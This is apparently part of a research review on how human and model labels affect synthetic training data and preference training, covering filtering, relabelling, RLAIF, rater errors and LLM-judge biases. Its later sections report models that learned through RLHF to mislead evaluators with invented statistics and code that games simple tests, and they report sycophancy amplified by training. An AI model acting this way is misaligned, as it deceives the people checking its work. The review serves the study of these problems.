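In one respect, the simulation probably overstates how well human labellers would do. The trained models learned from the same datasets that the test questions came from, so they had picked up those datasets' conventions, such as where irritation ends and anger begins. A newly hired annotator would not know these conventions. But a good annotator could correct mistakes that a trained model cannot detect. None of the models trained on the replaced labels did better than the model that supplied the labels, and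 labels from a person might not impose the same limit.

### Removing out-of-scope examples

Some generated texts had no correct label. GPT-3 wrote a headline that read only "Valid News", a film review that was just the film's title, and tweets that gave advice instead of expressing an emotion. Chung and colleagues tested removing such texts. One author looked at 360 texts per task and marked those that were out of scope, which made up 21% of the emotion tweets but under 4% of the texts for every other task. Four tasks had so few that the researchers left those tasks out. They then trained proxy classifiers on the author's marks and used them to filter the full datasets.

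Removing examples made the labels slightly more accurate in some cases and the text slightly less varied in others. It had no consistent effect on the trained models, even when the researchers compared datasets of the same size.

One possible reason is that filtering removes useful examples. The researchers suggest that some of the removed texts lay near the boundary between two classes. A tweet that mixes advice and joy is an awkward example, but it can help a model learn the limits of the joy class. The filters were also weak on some tasks. The proxy for film reviews was 97.2% accurate, but only 3.6% of the sampled reviews were out of scope, so a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 96.4% of the time. The emotion proxy improved much more on that baseline, with 95% accuracy against 79%.

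The experiment doesn't show whether correcting an example is better than discarding it. The researchers relabelled mislabelled texts when one of the available labels fit, and removed texts that fit none. They didn't test removing the mislabelled texts instead, which would have compared the two methods directly. The corrections also came from a strong labeller that could inspect every example, while the removals relied on proxies trained on 360 examples.

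### Crowd workers and a trained critic

Two slightly earlier projects used real human judgements on a larger scale. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 wrote sentence pairs modelled on difficult ones from an existing dataset, MultiNLI. A filter kept the half on which an existing classifier's predictions had varied most during its training. Two crowd workers then reviewed each of 118,724 pairs and could label, revise or discard it.

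The workers mostly labelled pairs and rarely revised them. The team kept 91% of the pairs, and only 3.5% of those included a revision. The low revision rate was partly deliberate, because workers in pilot studies who revised freely often reintroduced the stock phrasings that had spoiled earlier human-written datasets. The new labels mattered because GPT-3 often failed to write what the prompt asked for. It was asked to make a third of the pairs contradictions, but the workers gave that label to only 15% of the final dataset. Relabelling let the team keep pairs that didn't match the requested label but were good examples of another.

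On all eight outside test sets, a model trained on the resulting dataset did better than one trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger. On one of them, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3%. The team did not test the parts of the process separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the workers. Each test would have required another large dataset and another round of paid annotation.

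In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 generated 6.5 million everyday inferences, for example, that someone who starts running gets in shape. Crowd workers judged about 10,000 of them. The researchers trained a classifier, which they call a critic, on those judgements and used it to choose which inferences to discard.

| | Statements kept | Acceptable to human raters | Trained model's output acceptable |
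|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| Moderate critic | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Strict critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Human-written collection | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |

Discarding worked well here, and the model trained on the strictest selection beat the one trained on human writing. But the strict critic also discarded more than half of the acceptable statements. From these figures, it kept about 47% of them and 6% of the others (φ and ψ in the terms of Feng and colleagues). That loss matters little when GPT-3 can write millions more statements, but it would matter in a field where good examples are rare.

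After filtering with the critic, the share of statements that did not closely overlap with another rose from 68% to 80%, although West and colleagues had expected the critic to favour safe, similar statements. Part of this rise may be automatic, because the measure compares inferences about the same event and filtering leaves fewer of them to overlap. The number of distinct statements still fell from 4.4 million to 2 million.

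### Discarding faulty questions and conversations

More recent studies have used general LLM judges to discard examples, and small human audits to check the judges. In *DKL*, three domain experts reviewed each of 100 sampled question-and-answer pairs about two technical manuals, and a fourth settled three-way disagreements. They found 24 pairs ill-formed because the question or the reference answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without its original context. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, removed about 71% of these, or about 17 pairs.

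The team then applied the judge to all 2,694 pairs, and it discarded 827. If the experts' error rates and the 71% held for the full sets, about 540 of the discarded pairs were ill-formed and the rest, about a third, were sound. This estimate is rough because the sample was small. The team used the filter on test questions, so the study doesn't show whether it would improve training data. Some of the discarded questions were probably easy to repair, since a question that lacks context may need only the name of the product it refers to.

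In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a longer series of checks. Their system generates pairs of conversations in which one conversation contains a single planted flaw that LLM judges have to find. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote 1,200 pairs, then checked them with access to the intended answers and approved 821. The team dropped another 118 because all 21 judges being tested gave the same verdict on each, which left 703.

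The authors then audited by hand 120 of the conversation pairs that had passed three automated checks by a strong model. They flagged 17 (14%) as ambiguous or wrongly labelled, in some cases because the supposedly better conversation had a flaw of its own. The main text describes the sample as uniformly random, but the appendix says it was drawn from pairs suspected to be bad. If the appendix is right, 14% overstates the error rate in the whole set.

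The audit was also not an independent human check. Only one author examined each pair, and that author could see all 21 judges' verdicts and reasoning. The instructions recommended starting with the pairs that most judges got wrong and asking another LLM about disputed facts. This may well be an efficient way to find errors, but it is likely to miss those that all the judges missed.

Most of the flagged pairs were among those the judges found hardest, so Tang and colleagues discarded the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs without looking at each one. To support this choice, they trained a small model on 100 pairs from each of three difficulty bands. Training on the easiest band gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest, which they attribute to wrong labels in the hardest band. Difficulty alone could also explain some of the gap, since Dohmatob and colleagues found that hard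 examples help mainly when data is plentiful, and 100 pairs is very few. If so, the cut also removes sound pairs that would have separated the best judges from the rest, a drawback Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Repairing rejected examples automatically

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* compares permanently discarding generated examples that fail a check with repairing them automatically. Three small Qwen3 models wrote about 24,000 question-and-answer pairs from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, and the researchers planted faults in roughly a fifth of the pairs. An LLM judge then made two checks, one on whether the source supported the answer and one on general quality.

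How the system repaired a question-answer pair depended on why it had failed. If the source did not support the answer, the system tried other temperatures, a stricter prompt that allowed only claims from the source, and a new question. If the quality was poor, the judge named the worst aspect and a model rewrote the answer once. Repaired pairs had to go through the checks again, and about half of those repaired for lack of support then failed on quality.

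When rejection was final, 14,047 pairs remained. Repairing rejected pairs raised this to 19,940, an increase of 42%. Much of that gain came from matching the repair to the type of fault, at least for the larger generators. With the largest generator, 88.5% of pairs eventually passed under matched repair, compared with 72.2% when the system just asked for a new answer up to five times. With the smallest, the gap was narrower, at 71.6% compared with 68.4%.

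A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean better data, because the same judge that rejected a pair also decided whether the repair had worked, and no person looked at the results. With the largest generator, about 20% of pairs started with a planted fault but only 11.5% of pairs were still rejected at the end, so at least two-fifths of the faulty pairs ended up in the accepted data, either repaired or never caught. The judge was also lenient. On a separate set of dialogue answers with known labels, only 36% of those that passed its source check were faithful to the source.

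The effect on training was small. The researchers trained a model on about 3,000 examples from each version of the data and measured how closely its answers matched reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smallest generator, filtering raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539, and repair raised it to 0.538. With the largest, the scores were 0.573 without filtering, 0.576 with filtering and 0.559 with repair. The researchers warn that differences of this size may be noise. Because the training sets were about the same size, the comparison did not measure the main advantage of repair, which is that it produces more data.

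### Replacing human data in growing shares

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) estimated the value of human work by gradually replacing human examples with ones that GPT-3.5 had written from the same evidence, while keeping the size of each training set fixed. They used eight datasets, four on checking claims against evidence and four on answering questions about a text.

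Replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data usually made little difference, but replacing the last 10% often hurt performance more than all the earlier replacements together. In training sets of 5,000 examples, models did reliably better with 125 human examples than with none. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the data. On most of the claim-checking datasets, the synthetic examples contained fewer duplicates than the human ones, so a lack of variety was not the cause. The synthetic examples did, however, copy more of their wording from the evidence.

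The researchers also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would have the same effect as 200 human ones. They fitted a curve in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of synthetic examples, so each doubling adds the same amount. If a doubling adds half a point and 200 human examples add 1.5 points, adding the human examples has the same effect as doubling the synthetic data three times, to eight times its original size. The median estimate was 237 extra synthetic examples on one dataset and about 37,000 on another. Because the estimates vary so much and some fall outside the range of the data, they are best taken as a sign that human examples can be hard to replace.

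One of the eight datasets was WANLI, whose "human" examples are the ones Liu and colleagues built. GPT-3 wrote nearly all of their text, and people contributed mainly the labels. The study estimated that 200 of these examples were as useful as about 17,000 model-written examples that nobody had checked. This is the closest the study comes to measuring human curation rather than human writing.

Curation can't fully explain the benefit of the WANLI examples, because they also came from the same collection as the test questions and had passed a filter for difficulty. Ashok and May partly addressed the shared source by testing models on datasets the models had not been trained on, and more synthetic data still made performance worse. They did not filter or correct the synthetic examples, so good automated curation might close much of the gap.

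### Real annotators

Real annotators disagree with each other, unlike a simulated labeller, which always gives the same answer to the same question. The two crowd workers who reviewed each WANLI pair reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 on the pairs that neither revised. Many of their disagreements came from ambiguous text rather than carelessness. In one case, they disagreed about whether a fall of "almost half" contradicts the statement that crime had not fallen by half. The team chose one of the two labels at random, so a model trained on the data would learn that label as the correct answer.

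Annotators' mistakes also affect the choice between correcting and discarding. Suppose that the 1,000 generated question-and-answer pairs all have yes-or-no answers, 400 of them wrong, and that an annotator accurately judges 90% of the correct pairs and 90% of the wrong ones. The annotator approves 540 correct pairs and 40 wrong ones, and rejects 60 correct and 360 wrong. The developer can then either discard the rejected pairs or switch their answers.

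| | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rejected pairs | 540 | 40 | 7% |
| Reverse rejected answers | 900 | 100 | 10% |

For the same human effort, correcting examples gives 360 more correct pairs than discarding them, but also 60 more wrong ones. This is probably worthwhile if data is scarce, but not if the generator can easily write more. With open-ended answers, correction would also take longer and add new mistakes.

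The 14.4-point gain that Chung and colleagues found is therefore an estimate for a consistent labeller that already follows the test's conventions, working on data from a weak generator. Correction will probably help less with current generators, because it helped little on tasks where GPT-3 already labelled its text well. WANLI is better evidence that ordinary crowd workers can make model-written text useful, but its results don't separate their contribution from the filter's. None of these teams compared the options directly, which would require randomly assigning the same faulty examples to real annotators for relabelling, editing or removal, and then training models on the results at equal cost.

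## Experiments comparing human and model preference labels

Researchers can compare human and model preference labels fairly directly. They have people and a model label the same pairs of answers, train one system on each set of labels, and ask people which system they prefer. When a Google team did this in 2023, people preferred the two systems about equally.

### The 2023 comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless answers in a conversation. The human labels came from existing datasets, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and over 40,000 comparisons for each conversation task. PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model, judged the same pairs to produce the model labels.

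The researchers recorded the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer. They did this twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results. If a summary got 70% when it came first and 50% when it came second, its label was 60%. They then used each set of labels in the usual RLHF steps, training a reward model and then a much smaller version of PaLM 2. Three human raters per item ranked the summaries and ranked answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmful or not.

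| | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained systems with each other, they preferred the one trained on model labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Both systems wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which probably impressed the raters. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against that model to 61% and 59%, which are still about equal.

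Lee and colleagues estimate that a label costs $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a model. The human figure is based on a commercial per-word rate, and the model figure is based on GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. Neither includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the system.

On a sample of helpful conversations, PaLM 2's labels matched the human ones only about 69% of the time. The reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels predicted new human choices with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. A reward model can apparently be wrong about many pairs and still improve a language model, as Rad and colleagues found for imperfect checks.

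A tie like this doesn't rule out a real difference. If raters had compared 500 pairs of answers, for example, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 54%. The human labels also came from existing datasets, so the result gives little evidence of how a model would compare with experts or with people who had time to check facts. Better labels did matter in another test. Two prompts produced summary labels that agreed with people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time, and raters preferred the system trained on the labels with higher agreement 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length).

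The gap in harmlessness is harder to interpret because a system that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, and the raters did not also score the answers for helpfulness. For summaries, combining human and model labels did no better than using human labels alone.

### Feedback from a stronger model

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the model it helped to train, so the gain might have come from the bigger model's ability and not from the feedback itself. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this with other models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call the model that writes example answers the teacher and the model that compares answers the critic. In popular open datasets of the time, the teacher was often GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4.

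The researchers first trained several open models, including Llama and Mistral, to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, and the models trained on its choices. For most models, this raised the score by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts. Imitating GPT-4's answers, with no feedback step, worked as well or better for every model they tried. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

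GPT-4 was also the judge in the final test, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences. One possible explanation is that feedback can reinforce good answers only if some appear in the comparisons. In a simulation, the student's typical answer ranked around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Learning from comparisons of the student's own answers improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more.

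Sharma and colleagues used no human labels, so their experiment cannot show whether people or models label better. But it does give developers the option of buying a strong model's answers instead of its preferences. This may be cheaper, because a critic has to read two answers for every label. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones.

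A stronger labelling model can't explain all of the Google result either. When the labelling model was the same size as the model being trained, raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. For helpful conversations, the starting model scored its own answers directly during training, and raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

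*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) is further evidence that a labeller need not be large. Feedback from a weak model matched or beat human feedback. In some cases, a 125-million-parameter model specialized for the task gave better feedback than GPT-4, which was only prompted.

### Skywork's mixture of people and models

Whereas these studies treated people and models as alternatives, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined them to build a series of reward models for the Chinese company Skywork AI. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, over 99% of which contained LLM-written text. The existing labels were of little use without curation. In an early test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small, good starting set did not improve the reward model.

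The first stage of curation ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. LLMs wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, whether the choice was objective or subjective, and what a good answer would need. Trained annotators then checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and LLMs, and had to search when a fact needed checking, but made the final decision themselves.

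A group of LLMs labelled other pairs, and a reward model learned from those labels. The researchers tested it on the pairs that people had checked and looked for its weak spots. For each checked pair, the system could fetch similar pairs for the LLMs to label next. The number it fetched, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5.

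A wrong prediction brought in eight similar pairs. A correct prediction brought in four if it was hesitant (p = 0.6) and one if it was confident (p = 0.9). For each new pair, the LLMs saw similar pairs that people had checked, along with the human labels, and then voted on its label.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without more human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's public label, the system could keep the pair without relabelling it. Otherwise, the LLMs decided, again guided by human-checked examples. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. This filter kept a pair if the second model and either the first reward model or the LLMs agreed with the public label.

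The process kept 26 million pairs. Fewer than 500,000, or under 2% of that number, went through full human verification. The annotators' pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over about nine months suggests a figure closer to 100,000. Each human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

### What the human work added

To test whether human guidance mattered, the Skywork team repeated the first stage without it, using a reward model and LLMs. The table shows the trained reward models' average benchmark scores after eight rounds. The starting score was 71.0.

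| | Doubtful pairs dropped | Some labels also reversed |
|---|---|---|
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

The right-hand column is an example of large-scale correction. As with yes-or-no answers, reversing a rejected label takes no extra work. Reversal added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, probably because the unguided models were wrong more often when they rejected a label.

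The gain from human annotation depended heavily on the tools and instructions annotators had. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the LLM's notes, and 3.2 points when they had search engines, LLM tools and the full instructions. The three conditions used different batches of pairs, which had given scores up to 0.6 points apart before curation, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. In a separate test of a single round, LLMs working alone added only 0.1 points.

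These figures are compatible with the tie at Google. Unaided people and unaided models were about equally useful in both projects, and the large gains at Skywork came from people with tools and from models with human examples.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured how often each kind of annotator agreed with the human-checked labels. The columns separate objective choices, such as which answer is factually correct, from subjective ones, where reasonable people may differ.

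| Annotator | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The reference set favours the mixed method. The people who made it used LLMs and followed guidelines that LLMs had drafted, and an LLM had labelled many of the objective pairs before the annotator saw them. Unaided people therefore lost points whenever they disagreed with aided ones, even if the aided ones were wrong. The retrieved examples also came from the reference set, so they showed the models how these annotators tended to decide. This probably explains part of the rise from 77% to 84% on subjective pairs, where there may be no right answer. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, so all four methods would probably do worse on a random sample.

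Labels from outside the project provide a fairer test. On a benchmark of 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on chatbot answers, Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.3%. The best earlier open reward models scored about 64%, though some were almost nine times larger. On a benchmark with checkable answers, Skywork's model scored 83.4%, compared with about 64% for the best earlier open model. These results show that the mixed method produced good training data, although the true size of its lead in the agreement table remains uncertain.

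Current models might need less human help. When all the LLMs from the project voted as a single judge, they averaged 86.0% across seven benchmarks, about the same as the main reward model. That group included newer and stronger models than were available in the early rounds. The researchers say they could not afford to test fully automatic curation with the latest reasoning models.

### Hate-speech labels at two prices

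*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of human and model labels for the same task. The labels were classifications of human-written text, not preferences. Annotators decided whether German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants, as opposed to critical of immigration policy.

Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 for training, with one label each, and kept the other 1,200, with several labels each, for testing. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, labelled all 25,974 comments in the collection. The researchers trained four small language models on the different sets of labels. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages the two scores.

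| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

The $28 also covers GPT-5.2's labels for the 1,200 test comments. With equal numbers of labels, the human and GPT-5.2 labels performed about equally well on three of the four models. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than the human labels on three models and worse on german-bert. The main advantage of the GPT-5.2 labels was therefore their price. They cost about a tenth of a cent each, compared with eight cents for human labels, so the team could buy far more of them.

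The test should have favoured the human labels, since the same crowd workers supplied the correct answers by majority vote. But the human training labels were the cheapest kind, with only one per comment. Single labels were very noisy because the workers often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 on comments with three labels). Using three labels per comment would have reduced the noise but roughly tripled the cost.

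The wording of the task affected both human and model labels. In a pilot with one general question, human agreement was very low. The researchers then split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. GPT-5.2 also improved, labelling 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile with the single question and 34% with the two questions, which was close to the human rate.

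Even with the better wording, GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. An open model, Qwen3.5, had the same problem. Classifiers trained on the human labels made about two false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, as did classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels. Those trained on the full set of Qwen3.5 labels made about three.

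The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The human-trained classifiers made 2–14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 11–30% for those trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A moderation system that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore catch fewer of the model-trained classifiers' mistakes.

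### Tasks on which the results agree

The results are most consistent for summaries and everyday helpfulness, where systems trained on model labels have performed about as well as those trained on ordinary human labels. Models with tools also do well on mathematics, code and factual questions. The Skywork researchers found LLMs more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, partly because no annotator is an expert in every subject.

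People have a larger advantage over models on subjective choices. In Skywork's agreement table, unaided people led unaided models by 13 points on subjective pairs and 6 on objective ones. The border-control comments are a similar case, because the judgment depends on how German readers understand a political remark.

On expert tasks, models can come close to professional opinion. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists checked 200 model-made preference labels on replies to counselling clients. One agreed with 184 of them and the other with 170, and they agreed with each other 87% of the time. These figures imply that both therapists rejected about 10 labels, or 5%. This check doesn't show whether training on the therapists' own labels would have produced a better counsellor. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as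 the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's biases could do serious harm.

Automated labelling is harder in languages with little training data. *Relic* (2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored safe and unsafe answers to a harmful request in English, Hindi and Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. In Bodo, the unsafe answers got higher scores. Training on such scores would push a model towards unsafe answers. Human preference labels are also hard to collect in these languages, so a developer may have no good source of either human or automated labels.

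A small number of human labels may be enough to teach a model an unusual preference. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity, using at most 500 human-labelled pairs. The classifier then labelled over 50,000 more pairs for training. This consistently beat training directly on the few human labels, and in most settings it was competitive with using 50 to 100 times as many. Galatolo also found that a model's internal activity separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly after training on mainstream preferences. The separation disappeared when the target group's preferences differed from the mainstream, so such a model is likely to be a poor judge for that group.

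## Audits of errors made by human raters and automated filters

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can affect training very differently. Random errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but systematic errors skew the labels in a consistent direction, so a model learns them.

When raters compare equally good answers, one worded confidently and the other cautiously, each style should win half the time if the raters' errors are random. The observed share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs and 0.5 percentage points in a sample of 10,000. But if raters score an answer 0.5 higher for confident wording, the confident answer wins 62% of the time under the standard formula for preference labels. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of that 62% without removing the bias, and the reward model learns to score confident answers 0.5 higher.

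In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs in which the two answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Real raters also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, although they would not get all of them wrong.

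Random errors still do some harm. Randomly swapping about 16% of labels halved the gap between the smaller reward model's scores for better and worse answers. Halving the gap for the larger model took about 33%. This change barely shows up in accuracy, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss it.

### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors a single quality score reflects. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten types of error, and another group rated the quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The texts were mostly model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusals to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less, so a model trained on such ratings gets only a weak signal about accuracy.

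The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the workers. For comparison, the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this may be partly because better answers were more assertive.

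The workers rated deliberately mismatched answers lower over 97% of the time, so carelessness does not explain these results. But they also marked those answers as less factual, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether the facts were correct. A bad first impression apparently influenced every other judgement they made about an answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model is trained to win human approval. They used two small open models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. The first was rewarded by reward models trained on human judgements, and the second for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot. The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before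 and after training.

The models barely improved at the tasks, but people approved their answers more often. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages are the rate at which wrong examples are kept (ψ), which training raised in this case. The trained reading model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the simple tests evaluators made up, and evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs than on the original model's.

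The reading task was very hard. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Each question had two possible answers, so guesses would be wrong half the time. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 43% of the time before the model was trained and 59% afterwards. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can't check the work, which is common but not universal. When Wen and colleagues trained on correct answers instead of approval, the models misled people far less often.

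### Agreement and flattery

People also favor answers that agree with them, and models' tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that average satisfaction was lower with an assistant designed to be objective (3.76) than with the ordinary one (4.41).

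*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people's ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, then fell when the validation became excessive.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found no clear human preference for flattery. The researchers rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as flattery, length or jargon, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, while LLM judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. One likely reason is that the human raters were judging replies to somebody else. The flattery was also heavy, with phrases like "your insightful question". Paid raters who read other people's conversations may therefore be less biased towards agreement than users who rate replies to themselves.

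Training can amplify even a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions under which this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In a simple case, a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point higher than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β, where β measures how strongly training optimizes for the reward. The model agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2.

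Real answers differ in more than whether they agree with the user, so Shapira and colleagues compare average rewards. Under weak training, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a false claim score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. A model that already almost never agrees with false claims will change little. In the team's experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. Lambert cites a real case in which an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic.

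### Raters without a settled view

Raters may disagree because they hold different values or because they understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possibility, that some raters have no real opinion and answer because the task requires it. In political surveys, which have the same problem, people asked the same question months apart sometimes give nearly unrelated answers.

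Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets, one of them PRISM. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all the reversals. The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

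Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on them. In Wu's study, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. In 200 cases, four per person, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Some of the justifications still matched the original choice, so the people who wrote them had not picked at random.

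Adding raters helps only if their errors differ. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that annotators can all agree on an item and still be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could lead raters to make the same errors, though it did not measure this. If contractors use AI to rate items, their errors may also resemble those of LLM judges.

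### Position, style and layout

LLM judges have biases that people lack or have to a smaller degree. A well-known one is position bias, a preference for the answer shown first or second. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges, with answers shown in both orders. They extend the standard preference formula with a position effect b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + b) if A comes first,

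P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) − b) if A comes second.

The usual remedy for a judge's position bias is to show both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did with PaLM 2, but this only partly corrects it. Suppose the judge's preferences follow a logistic model in which answer A scores 1 point higher than B apart from position, and being shown first adds 2 points. The judge then prefers A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without position bias the figure would be 73%. Estimating the position effect separately recovers the 73%. A reward model that scores one answer at a time has no position bias.

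Cai and colleagues also list self-enhancement, a judge's preference for its own output, among the known biases. This matters for curation because developers often use the same model to write and filter data. Self-filtering can still be useful, as Llama-2's results in the summarization test by Feng and colleagues show.

The most common biases concern style. Across the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the models' preferences contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models chose answers with added lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists nearly as much. Reward models disagreed with people most on vague answers and jargon, where they contradicted them more than half the time.

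Part of the reward models' preference for features such as lists and jargon comes from human labels. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one answer in a pair had a list, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Training had apparently amplified a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference.

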